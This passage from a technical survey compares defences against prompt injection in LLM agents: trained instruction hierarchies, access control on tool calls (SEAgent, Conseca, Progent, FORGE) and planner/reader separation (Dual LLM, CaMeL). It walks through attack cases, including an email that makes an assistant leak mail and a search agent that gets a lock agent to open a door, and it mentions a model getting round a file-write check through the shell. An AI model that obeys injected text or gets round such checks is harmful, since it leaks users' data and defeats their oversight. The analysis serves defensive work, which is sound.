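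The "no authority" level is important because ranking alone would not stop the Project X attack. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

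Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, and the model ignores a role whose instructions would leave none. The user's request limits the assistant to responses that send the summary to the manager. The attacker's instructions are to also send a private email to an outside address. A single response can do both, so under this formula the assistant should obey the attacker too. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by treating unrelated instructions as conflicting, and the Model Spec avoids it by giving tool results no authority. Processor rings don't have this problem because they restrict code in ring 3 whether or not it conflicts with code in ring 0.

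The levels also depend on developers putting text in the right message. The Model Spec describes the user role as a place for input from users and a catch-all for data the developer wants to provide. An application that pastes a document into a user message without marking it as quoted or untrusted therefore gives that document the user's authority.

### Marking instructions and data

Several variants try to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer to the model. One uses reserved tokens, which the tokenizer can keep for marking boundaries and never produce from ordinary text. StruQ, a method from 2024, separates the prompt from the data with such tokens and trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data. LLMON, a markup language from IBM, adds named tags that let the prompt's writer specify which instruction to run on which piece of data. Hind, Ahmed and colleagues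 (2026) point out in *LLMON* that the usual role markers do not reliably enforce the separation by themselves.

Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two responses to the same input. In SecAlign, the favoured response answers the user and the other obeys an injection. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds such pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions, running a Python program for each instruction to produce its response. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily. It describes the rule that tool output must not override platform safety as "no write up", which is Biba's integrity rule applied to instructions.

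Other variants change how the model represents the text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Instructional segment embeddings add a second list that depends on the source of the text. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different representation in an email than in a user's request. Both methods mark every token, however far it is from the boundary, but the model still has to learn from training how the mark should affect its behavior.

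### Compared with a processor ring

A processor compares a program's privilege level, which the program cannot set, with the level the memory requires, and the program's contents do not affect the result. With a trained hierarchy, the harness puts a marker in front of an email to show that it is a tool result. This first step can be about as reliable as the processor's record of the current level if the marker is a reserved token that the harness never produces from outside text, because the email then cannot contain a forged marker.

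The next step is different because the model computes its output from the marker and the email together. The marker makes the model less likely to obey the email, but clever wording in the email can weaken that effect. The model does not separately compare two privilege levels, and no exception alerts the harness if the model obeys the email. The email may also imitate a system message using ordinary text rather than reserved tokens. Guo and colleagues include such imitations in their tests because models can mistake them for real system messages.

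The trained hierarchy also has no equivalent of the gates that limited where Multics programs could enter an inner ring. A user who tells an assistant to deal with the requests in an inbox gives some authority to everyone who writes to that inbox, and the model must infer from the user's wording how much authority to give them.

Training can make a labelling mistake more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that both ordinary training conversations and deliberate hierarchy training teach models to trust system and user messages, because the instructions in those messages are usually obeyed. Text wrongly marked as privileged then has more influence than it would on a model without this training. This trust would make the forged session records that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI loaded as user messages more effective.

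### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The only way to know how often a determined attacker gets past a trained tendency is to measure it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding success) and a competition with over 500 human participants. The table shows the automated attacks' success rate against each prompt injection defence for which the paper reports one.

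| Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets text apart with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Preference training, using a version of SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags injections | Above 90% |
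| PIGuard | A separate detector flags injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against the first two defences as little as 1%. The rates in the table are not comparable with each other because the tests differed. For example, the attacker in the StruQ test only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The automated attackers also had many attempts and detailed feedback, which the sender of a single email would lack. But the human participants had limited feedback, and on a selected subset of scenarios and defences they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

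The instruction hierarchy was not one of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues attributed the failure of the trained defences to training against fixed or weak attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, training had given meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks as the model improved.

Guo and colleagues, a group at OpenAI that includes Nasr, applied this approach to the hierarchy. Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and an empty space for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model writes a message for that space, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. A short program, rather than another model, checks whether the final response satisfies the high-ranking instruction. Some tasks count refusal as failure, so that the model does not simply refuse whenever a password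 appears.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025. Its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves more than one failure in ten. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. Performance in ordinary use declined slightly, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71% to 66%. The trained model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, so it has the same weakness as AgentDojo's built-in attacks.

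### An audit by Anderson's criteria

Li and colleagues graded defences by Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, the check that every access must pass. The table shows their grades, with similar defences combined.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt, Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy, StruQ, SecAlign | Partly | No | No |
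| Code that intercepts tool calls, limits on tools, information flow control, monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constraint languages, formally specified policies, host sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grades for trained defences are inconsistent. Li and colleagues write that the instruction hierarchy fails all three requirements, but they give it partial credit for the first, "always invoked", in their table. On tampering, they argue that injected text can override a rule in the prompt because both are part of the model's input. This is true of a system prompt, but a trained tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. An email cannot alter the weights unless it ends up in the training data, though it can get past the tendency, as the adaptive attacks did. The partial credit would therefore make more sense under "tamper-proof", with a plain "no" under "always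 invoked".

Li and colleagues first define "verifiable" as Anderson did, as small and simple enough to be shown correct, but they grade the third column by whether someone can check the policy in advance. Host sandboxes pass this easier test, but many would fail Anderson's because they depend on an ordinary operating system kernel, which is much larger than the GCOS III supervisor he considered too big to verify.

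The good grades in the table's lower rows also describe designs at their best. Gemini CLI's check on file writes, for example, was outside the model but not always invoked, so the model got around it by using the shell. The table's main division still holds, because software outside the model can apply a rule regardless of how an email is worded, and training cannot guarantee this.

### Whether a robust model would be enough

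*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons why the model should not be the only thing that authorises an action. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misread what the user permitted. Its behaviour can also change between runs or with small changes in the input, whereas a reference monitor checks each requested action against a stated policy. Some developers have reasonable grounds for preferring only to make the model robust. The paper accepts that better training has substantially reduced successful attacks, and that external controls take engineering work, slow agents down and block some legitimate tasks.

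The paper also conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always find a way past a model trained to separate instructions from data. The improvement in GPT-5-Mini shows that the failure rate can fall a long way, but a low rate is less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. If a model resisted 99% of injections and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fixed rule against sending mail outside the company would block all 100, provided it covered every route for sending mail.

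The first reason is weaker, because an explicit policy can also misstate the user's wishes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating requests into correct policies as an unsolved problem. But people can at least inspect a written policy, and narrowing it will not permit anything it previously prohibited, whereas a retrained model may allow actions it used to refuse.

Trained levels are still useful alongside external checks, partly because a model that ignores an injection can complete the user's task, which may remain unfinished if the harness blocks a tool call. Ignoring injections also leads to fewer blocked calls and fewer approval requests for the user to read.

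Some rules do not involve tool calls, so checking tool calls cannot enforce them. Guo and colleagues tested one such rule by giving the model the answer to a mathematics problem and telling it to offer a student hints without revealing the answer. The student then tried to extract it. To enforce this rule, a text filter would have to recognise every way of giving the answer away. Before the hierarchy training, GPT-5-Mini kept to the rule in 96% of cases when the rule was in the system message. The training raised this to 99%.

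In the Project X example, a fixed rule can prevent the private email from leaving the company but cannot check whether the summary is accurate. A model trained to ignore instructions in email is more likely to report the delays when the attacker asks it to leave them out. The training offers no protection if the attacker falsely states that the project is three months late, because that statement is not an instruction.

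## Mandatory access control on tool calls

Under mandatory access control, a central authority decides in advance which tool calls to refuse, and software outside the model enforces those decisions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harnesses that run one or several agents. Its system, SEAgent, decides whether a tool call may run based on where the information that led to it came from.

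### Labels, a graph and a policy

SEAgent needs labels on every tool, every agent and every database that the harness searches for text to add to a model's context. A tool has all five labels, a database has the last two, and an agent has only an integrity label.

| Label | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | LOCAL, EXTERNAL, PHYSICAL | Whether the tool acts on the machine itself, an outside service or a device such as a lock |
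| Action | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | What the tool does |
| Sensitivity | LOW, MODERATE, HIGH | How much harm the action could do |
| Privacy | GENERAL, PERSONAL | Whether the output may contain private information |
| Integrity | TRUSTED, UNFILTERED | Whether the output may contain hostile text |

The labels stay fixed while the system runs. A tool that reads email has the same integrity label whether the email comes from the user's manager or a stranger.

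As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between the user, agents, and tools. The graph starts with an edge from the user to the first agent. A tool call adds an edge from the agent to the tool, and the result adds an edge back. A message between agents adds an edge from the sender to the recipient.

In the paper's main example, a user asks a messaging agent to read new text messages. One message tells it to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The messaging agent passes this on, and the settings agent calls the uninstall tool. Just before that call runs, the graph contains this path:

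message-reading tool → messaging agent → settings agent → uninstall tool

SEAgent compares the graph with a set of policies, written in a syntax modelled on SELinux, the mandatory access control system in Linux. Each policy has three lines. The main policy against prompt injection works like this:

| Line | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` | Blocks the call if the other two lines match. The alternatives are `allow` and `ask`, which prompts the user. |
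| Path | `tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B` | Matches if information went from one tool, A, by way of something else, to another tool, B. |
| Rule | A is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED; B is WRITE or EXECUTE, with MODERATE or HIGH sensitivity | Limits the policy to cases where outside text may have led to a consequential action. |

The settings agent has the right to uninstall programs, so an ordinary permission check would let the call through. SEAgent blocks it because the path starts with a text message.

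This result depends on the label of the message-reading tool. Ji and colleagues label one such tool, for an online texting service, as EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, which matches the policy. But under their criteria, a tool that works on the machine's own resources is LOCAL, and that could reasonably include one that reads messages stored on a phone. The policy would then not match, even though a stranger wrote the message.

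The asterisk in the path is also a problem. Ji and colleagues intend it to cover indirect routes, but their published matching algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes. As written, the asterisk stands for exactly one node, so the pattern would not match the uninstall path, which has two agents in the middle. The released program may handle this differently.

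SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If that policy's goal is `ask`, the user can refuse the call, allow it once or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always allow" adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the general policies. The rules are therefore mandatory for the agents, but the user can relax them with one hurried answer. The policies in the paper's tests all use `deny`, so the tests don't show how people would respond to `ask` prompts.

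### Memory between rounds

A round begins with a user's request and ends when the agents make no more calls. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent's memory to avoid two errors that can occur when a new round begins.

If the harness kept both the conversation and the graph, it would raise false alarms. A user might search the web in one round and ask for a photo in the next. The old graph would link the two, and SEAgent would treat the photo request as if it came from a web page.

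If the harness kept the conversation but cleared the graph, it would miss attacks. For example, a web page could contain an instruction for the agent to grant access to the user's location at the next request. The instruction would still be in the model's context, but the new graph would have no edge from the web search.

SEAgent clears both and restores only what the new request needs. It stores every user request, tool result and database result in a numbered list, along with its source. A separate model reads the list and returns the numbers of the relevant entries. The harness copies those entries into the agent's context and adds an edge from each entry's source to the agent. Because the model can return only numbers, it cannot turn text from a hostile web page into what looks like a trusted note. Ji and colleagues conclude that recalling an old entry is no more dangerous than reading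 it the first time.

When SEAgent recalls a stored entry, it can lose the record of where the text first came from. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page and passes some of its text to a formatting tool labelled TRUSTED. If SEAgent recalls the formatted text in a later round, it restores an edge from the formatting tool but not the earlier edge from the web page, so the text appears to have a trusted source.

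### A search agent that opens the front door

Ji and colleagues also demonstrate a confused deputy attack among agents. They ran AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, on AIOS, with each agent sending its messages to all the others. In their scenario, a user installs a third-party web browser application that includes a search agent. The user cannot see the search agent's system prompt, which instructs it to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before it searches for anything.

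The search agent has no access to the unlocking tool. But when the user asks for a search, the search agent broadcasts a request for help with the door, and the smart lock agent unlocks the door. Like Hardy's compiler, the smart lock agent uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. The attack also worked when the search agent was benign and the instruction came from a web page it had retrieved. The researchers reproduced the attack on the standard version of AutoGen and on a system where agents message each other directly.

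In the defended version, the search agent is labeled UNFILTERED and the unlocking tool has HIGH sensitivity. One of SEAgent's policies denies any path from an UNFILTERED agent to a tool whose sensitivity is not LOW, so the door stays locked. The smart lock agent did not take into account who made the request. The graph supplies that information, much as ring numbers did for addresses in Multics.

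This is a single case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks. The policy could also be very restrictive in a broadcast system, where one message from an unverified agent adds an edge to every agent that receives it. For the rest of the round, none of those agents could use a tool above LOW sensitivity, even for a task the user had requested.

### What the tests measured

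Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own model and has a central model plan the work. They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, to which they added attacks through poisoned databases. The table shows attack success rates, with ranges across types of harm.

| Attack | Undefended agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
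|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: trigger a harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: steal private data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% through the planning model, 3–6% through the tool models | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

The zeros are plausible because SEAgent's policies do not depend on the wording of an injection. But the paper does not report how many of AgentDojo's user tasks SEAgent completed, and its tool labels suggest the number would be low. The tool that retrieves received email is EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, and the tool that sends email is EXECUTE with MODERATE sensitivity. Under these labels, the policy against prompt injection blocks every email the agent tries to send after reading the mailbox in the same round.

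The Project X assistant therefore could not send the private email to the attacker, but it also could not send the summary to the manager. Another policy, which blocks email after the agent reads sensitive personal data, would stop the summary too. SEAgent's language allows rules about arguments, so an administrator could make an exception for the manager's address, but they would have to know in advance that this user would want to write to that manager.

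The researchers measured performance in ordinary use with API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools, 214 tasks and no attackers. They merged each conversation into a single request and switched off SEAgent's memory. Correctness is the percentage of tool calls and arguments that match the expected ones, and a false alarm is a harmless task treated as an attack.

| Tools needed | Correctness: undefended | Correctness: IsolateGPT | Correctness: SEAgent | False alarms: IsolateGPT | False alarms: SEAgent |
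|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as TRUSTED in real use, but anyone can edit most of its pages, so that label would also let real attacks through.

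Memory made a larger difference. On the original conversations with memory switched on, SEAgent's average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. On tasks that needed two tools, SEAgent scored 50.00% and the undefended agent scored 74.39%. Token use also rose by about a third, because the memory model's instructions are long relative to these short conversations.

In longer conversations among several agents, the memory saved tokens by passing on only selected entries. In travel planning, average use fell from 4,711 tokens to 3,181, while the share of goals achieved rose from 72% to 74%. In mortgage tasks, average use fell from 5,199 tokens to 3,172, and the share of goals achieved rose from 52% to 63%. But this benchmark describes its tools too briefly to label them, so the experiment used no labels or policies and tested only the memory design, not the access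 control.

### Labels, defaults and an ideal set of actions

Ideally a tool's developers would label it, but the benchmarks lacked the necessary details. Ji and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o1 propose the labels and people correct them. To test this method, they compared the model's labels with independent human labels for 80 tools. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity.

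One disagreement between the human and model labels would have changed a decision. People labelled the tool that opens a web page as EXECUTE with MODERATE sensitivity because it could take the user to a phishing site, while the model labelled it READ with LOW sensitivity. With the model's labels, the policy against prompt injection would not match, and SEAgent would let hostile text determine which page opens.

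When no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, so a missing policy, a wrong label or a path of unexpected length can each lead to permission. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite in 1975. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses everything that no rule permits. They reasoned that an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which someone notices, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. SELinux also refuses whatever its policy does not allow.

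Refusing by default would be safer, but someone would have to write a rule for every legitimate path. That is manageable for a web server, which does the same few things every day, but much harder for an assistant that may receive any request.

The paper's definition of privilege escalation has a similar difficulty. For a user request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, including the arguments of each tool call. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside T_q. The definition is useful because it covers sending an email to the wrong person as well as using a forbidden tool. But T_q is an ideal set that, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, is often unknown in advance.

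SEAgent never calculates T_q. Its policies can block actions in T_q, such as sending the summary to the manager. They can also allow actions outside it, such as deleting a file the user never mentioned, if no untrusted source is involved. The paper excludes the second case by assuming that agents exceed their authority only in response to hostile input. But *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports violations of access rules without any injection, and Gemini CLI's forbidden file write through the shell also involved no attacker.

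### Policies written for each task

If nobody can list every legitimate action in advance, a system could write a short list of permissions after the user makes a request and refuse everything else. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that uses a separate model to write the list.

The policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It does not receive the contents of emails, so an instruction in an email cannot affect the policy. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match and why. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy.

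The paper gives a sample policy for answering urgent work email on behalf of a user called Alice. The agent may send a message if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It may not delete anything. Such patterns are easy to get wrong. As printed, the recipient rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.org. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for future versions because such patterns are complex.

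In a test of Conseca on 20 office tasks, an agent without restrictions completed 14.0 on average, an agent with Conseca completed 12.0, and an agent that could not change anything completed none. Another test used a planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a colleague. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mailbox.

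A policy model that doesn't see untrusted text can't always identify the tools a task needs. If a user asks the agent to do what the manager's latest email says, for example, the tools needed depend on the contents of the email. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) handles this case by letting the policy change as the agent works.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. This needs approval because it would expand the agent's permissions. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts Slack messages to that name. This change takes effect automatically because it narrows the permissions. One of the recent emails contains an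 instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the policy model to propose permission to send email, that would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

Progent does not rely on a model to distinguish the two kinds of change. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for every tool. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, which means that the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow between approvals.

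But a smaller set is not always safer. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker controls the text where the agent finds the user's Slack name. The attacker could lead the policy model to restrict messages to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this change because it narrows the policy, and the agent could then send the summary only to the attacker.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping task success about the same. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged throughout, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Expansions made up 6% of updates, so reviewing them would take little time.

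The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee is useful only if someone refuses some expansions. The solver could not stop any in this setting, so the low rate reflects how well the policy model judged what each task needed. An attacker can try to influence that judgement with different wording, as with any other model.

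### Rules in a formal language

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, return to policies that are fixed before the agent starts. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and checks each action against rules in Datalog, a logical language first developed for databases. One rule is

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

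The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules define these terms. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. This definition is recursive, so it covers dependency paths of any length.

This rule handles the Project X example correctly. It blocks the private email to the outside address because the attacker's text and the mailbox's contents both precede it. It allows the summary because the manager is inside the company. Nobody needs to know the manager's name in advance or write a new policy for the task. However, the rule would also block a similar summary meant for an outside client.

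In FORGE, a denial overrides any permission, and the person who deploys the system chooses what happens when no rule applies. The four systems differ most in who writes the policy and in this default:

| System | Who writes the policy | What a rule can examine | Calls that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | A developer or administrator, in advance | The path of information, labels and arguments | Allowed |
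| Conseca | A model, for each task, from trusted text | The tool and its arguments | Refused |
| Progent | A model, for each task, with updates | The tool and its arguments | Refused |
| FORGE | A person, or a model translating written rules, in advance | The call, its history and the identities involved | Chosen at deployment |

FORGE guarantees that an action will not run if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the rules are true. The monitor covers only the tools and network libraries that FORGE has been connected to, so a program that opens a network connection in another way bypasses the monitor. A shell makes it especially hard to ensure that every relevant action passes through the monitor, as the experiments by Li and colleagues showed.

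Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to test a policy that checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. The policy lowered the attack success rate from 25.2% to 1.7%, but it also lowered the task success rate from 79.0% to 57.3%. AgentDojo's simpler defence, which withholds unneeded tools, had a task success rate of 72.4% and an attack success rate of 4.2%.

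Strict rules can also help an agent succeed. The researchers translated an airline's customer service rules into Datalog and tested three models on simulated customers. With FORGE enforcing the rules, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocked a forbidden booking or cancellation, it returned the reason, and the agent could correct the mistake. In a shop's customer service tasks, where the agents already made fewer mistakes, the rate rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

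### From a request to a rule

A phone app's developer can choose its permissions from a list because the app does a limited set of things. No developer can do this for a general agent, because each request defines a new task. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer should set the policy, and text from outside should never be able to expand it. However, an administrator knows the company's rules but not the user's current request, and the user may not be able to write formal rules, so Conseca and Progent use a model to write them. *AgentGuard* (2026) combines rules that users set through forms with checks by a model and manual review.

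A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is difficult to write as a formal policy, which needs a fixed list of possible actions and terms with exact meanings. Whether data is sensitive depends on the situation. The delay to Project X may be ordinary news to the manager but valuable to a competitor, and it may stop being a secret once the company announces it. "Share" is also hard to define. A list of ways to share data could easily omit the `ping` command, which the attack on Claude Code used.

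FORGE's rule about sensitive data depends on someone having marked which files are sensitive, so the hard part is marking the files correctly rather than writing the rule. The rule also doesn't account for what a message reveals. If an agent reads a secret file and then writes "everything is on schedule", the message counts as secret because it came after the file was read, even if the same sentence is on the company's website.

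How exactly a rule can be translated into a policy depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from any server on a list, unless the agent has since rewritten the file. A policy can express this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent uses a general shell tool instead, the policy receives only the text of each command and can only approximate the rule.

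According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy correctly translates a sentence only if both lead to the same decision in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this with certainty, because the sentence is ambiguous and something has to interpret it. The paper suggests three partial remedies: agreeing beforehand on what terms such as "sensitive" refer to, restricting how people may phrase rules, and finding a limit on how far a policy can depart from the original sentence. None of these yet exists in a general form.

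Even when a model writes the policy, enforcement can be guaranteed, because once the policy is in place, ordinary code applies it the same way however persuasive an email is. The policy may still not express what the user wanted, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every rule corresponds to a requirement. A program can also search the rules for contradictions.

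These checks would not catch every mistake. For the Project X request, a model might write a policy that allows email to any address at the user's company. The policy would be consistent and would stop the attacker in the original example, but it would not stop a malicious contractor with a company address. A person reviewing the policy might notice this, but only if they knew that contractors had such addresses and took the time to think about it.

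## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text

Conseca keeps emails away from the model that writes the policy, but the agent working under that policy still reads them before choosing its next tool call. A stricter design splits the agent's work between a model that chooses the tool calls without ever seeing the emails and a model that reads the emails but has no tools. This split is the closest equivalent in AI agents to the division between kernel and user mode.

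### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planner model, which Willison calls privileged, takes the user's request and has access to tools. The reader model, which Willison calls quarantined, processes any text that an outsider could have written. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes values between the two models.

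Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into the request, sends it to the reader and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The planner then sends a command to show `$VAR2` to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot cause a tool call because the planner receives the two names but not the text stored under them.

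Willison allowed one exception. If the reader sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can pass the answer to the planner after checking that it is exactly one of those categories.

The reader resembles a program in ring 3 that cannot make system calls and can only return a result. The planner resembles a kernel less closely. A kernel has to examine what user programs pass to it, and its developers write it to withstand hostile input. A language model cannot reliably withstand hostile input, so the controller keeps such input out of the planner's context.

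Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated, and any later feature that lets untrusted text reach the planning model would undo the protection. A user can also defeat the protection by pasting hostile text into a request. The reading model's output can still deceive the user, for example with instructions to copy encoded private data into a website.

### CaMeL

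The proposal also had a gap, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the reader extracts the details, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The controller then sends the document to the attacker, although the planner never saw the hostile line.

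Multics had a similar problem with the addresses that programs passed through its gates. Its processor solved this by recording which rings could have influenced each address. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), the Google DeepMind system, keeps a comparable record for every value an agent handles.

CaMeL's planner writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. For the Project X request, the program might look like this:

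```
emails = search_emails("Project X progress")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the progress reported here", emails)
manager = look_up_manager()
send_email(recipient=manager, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

The planner writes the whole program before any of it runs, so the attacker's email cannot add a second call to `send_email`. The reader may well follow the attacker's instructions, but it has no tools. It also receives only the search results, so it cannot reveal the private email at the top of the mailbox unless that email matched the search.

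A custom interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. Each value carries a tag listing its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are closer to labels than to the unforgeable references Hardy recommended. Before a tool runs, a policy written for that tool checks the tags on its arguments.

In this example, the manager's address comes from the company directory, which the attacker cannot change. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would therefore allow the email. In the example with Bob, the address comes from the meeting notes, so the same policy would stop the call or ask the user to approve it.

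A policy can also require that the recipient be permitted to read everything the message was based on, which could block the Project X summary. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers when they labelled AgentDojo's data. With those labels, CaMeL would have to ask the user before sending the manager a summary of emails the manager did not receive. Neither policy checks whether the summary is true.

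The separation also improves privacy, because the company that provides the planner never receives the user's emails. Reading is easier than planning, so the reader could be a small model on the user's own machine.

### CaMeL's results and costs

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but they do not name the model used. More recently, *AutoDojo* ran CaMeL's original code and policies on the 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks, using its own adaptive injections as the attack.

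| Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but every model completed far fewer tasks with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most injections, so CaMeL prevented few attacks on it, and its task completion rate fell by almost 30 percentage points.

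All the attacks recorded as successful against CaMeL were in the travel environment, and some of them may not have succeeded. Costa and colleagues tested a different planner that never saw untrusted text. AgentDojo recorded 12 successful attacks on it, also all in travel, but the researchers inspected these by hand and judged that none had actually succeeded.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects task success when its data policies are switched off. The paper used AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists, and ran CaMeL separately inside each agent. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separation therefore lowers task success even when no policy refuses anything,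 though less for models that plan better.

One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. An ordinary agent can look at a search result to see how it is arranged, but CaMeL needs the exact format of every tool's results in that tool's description.

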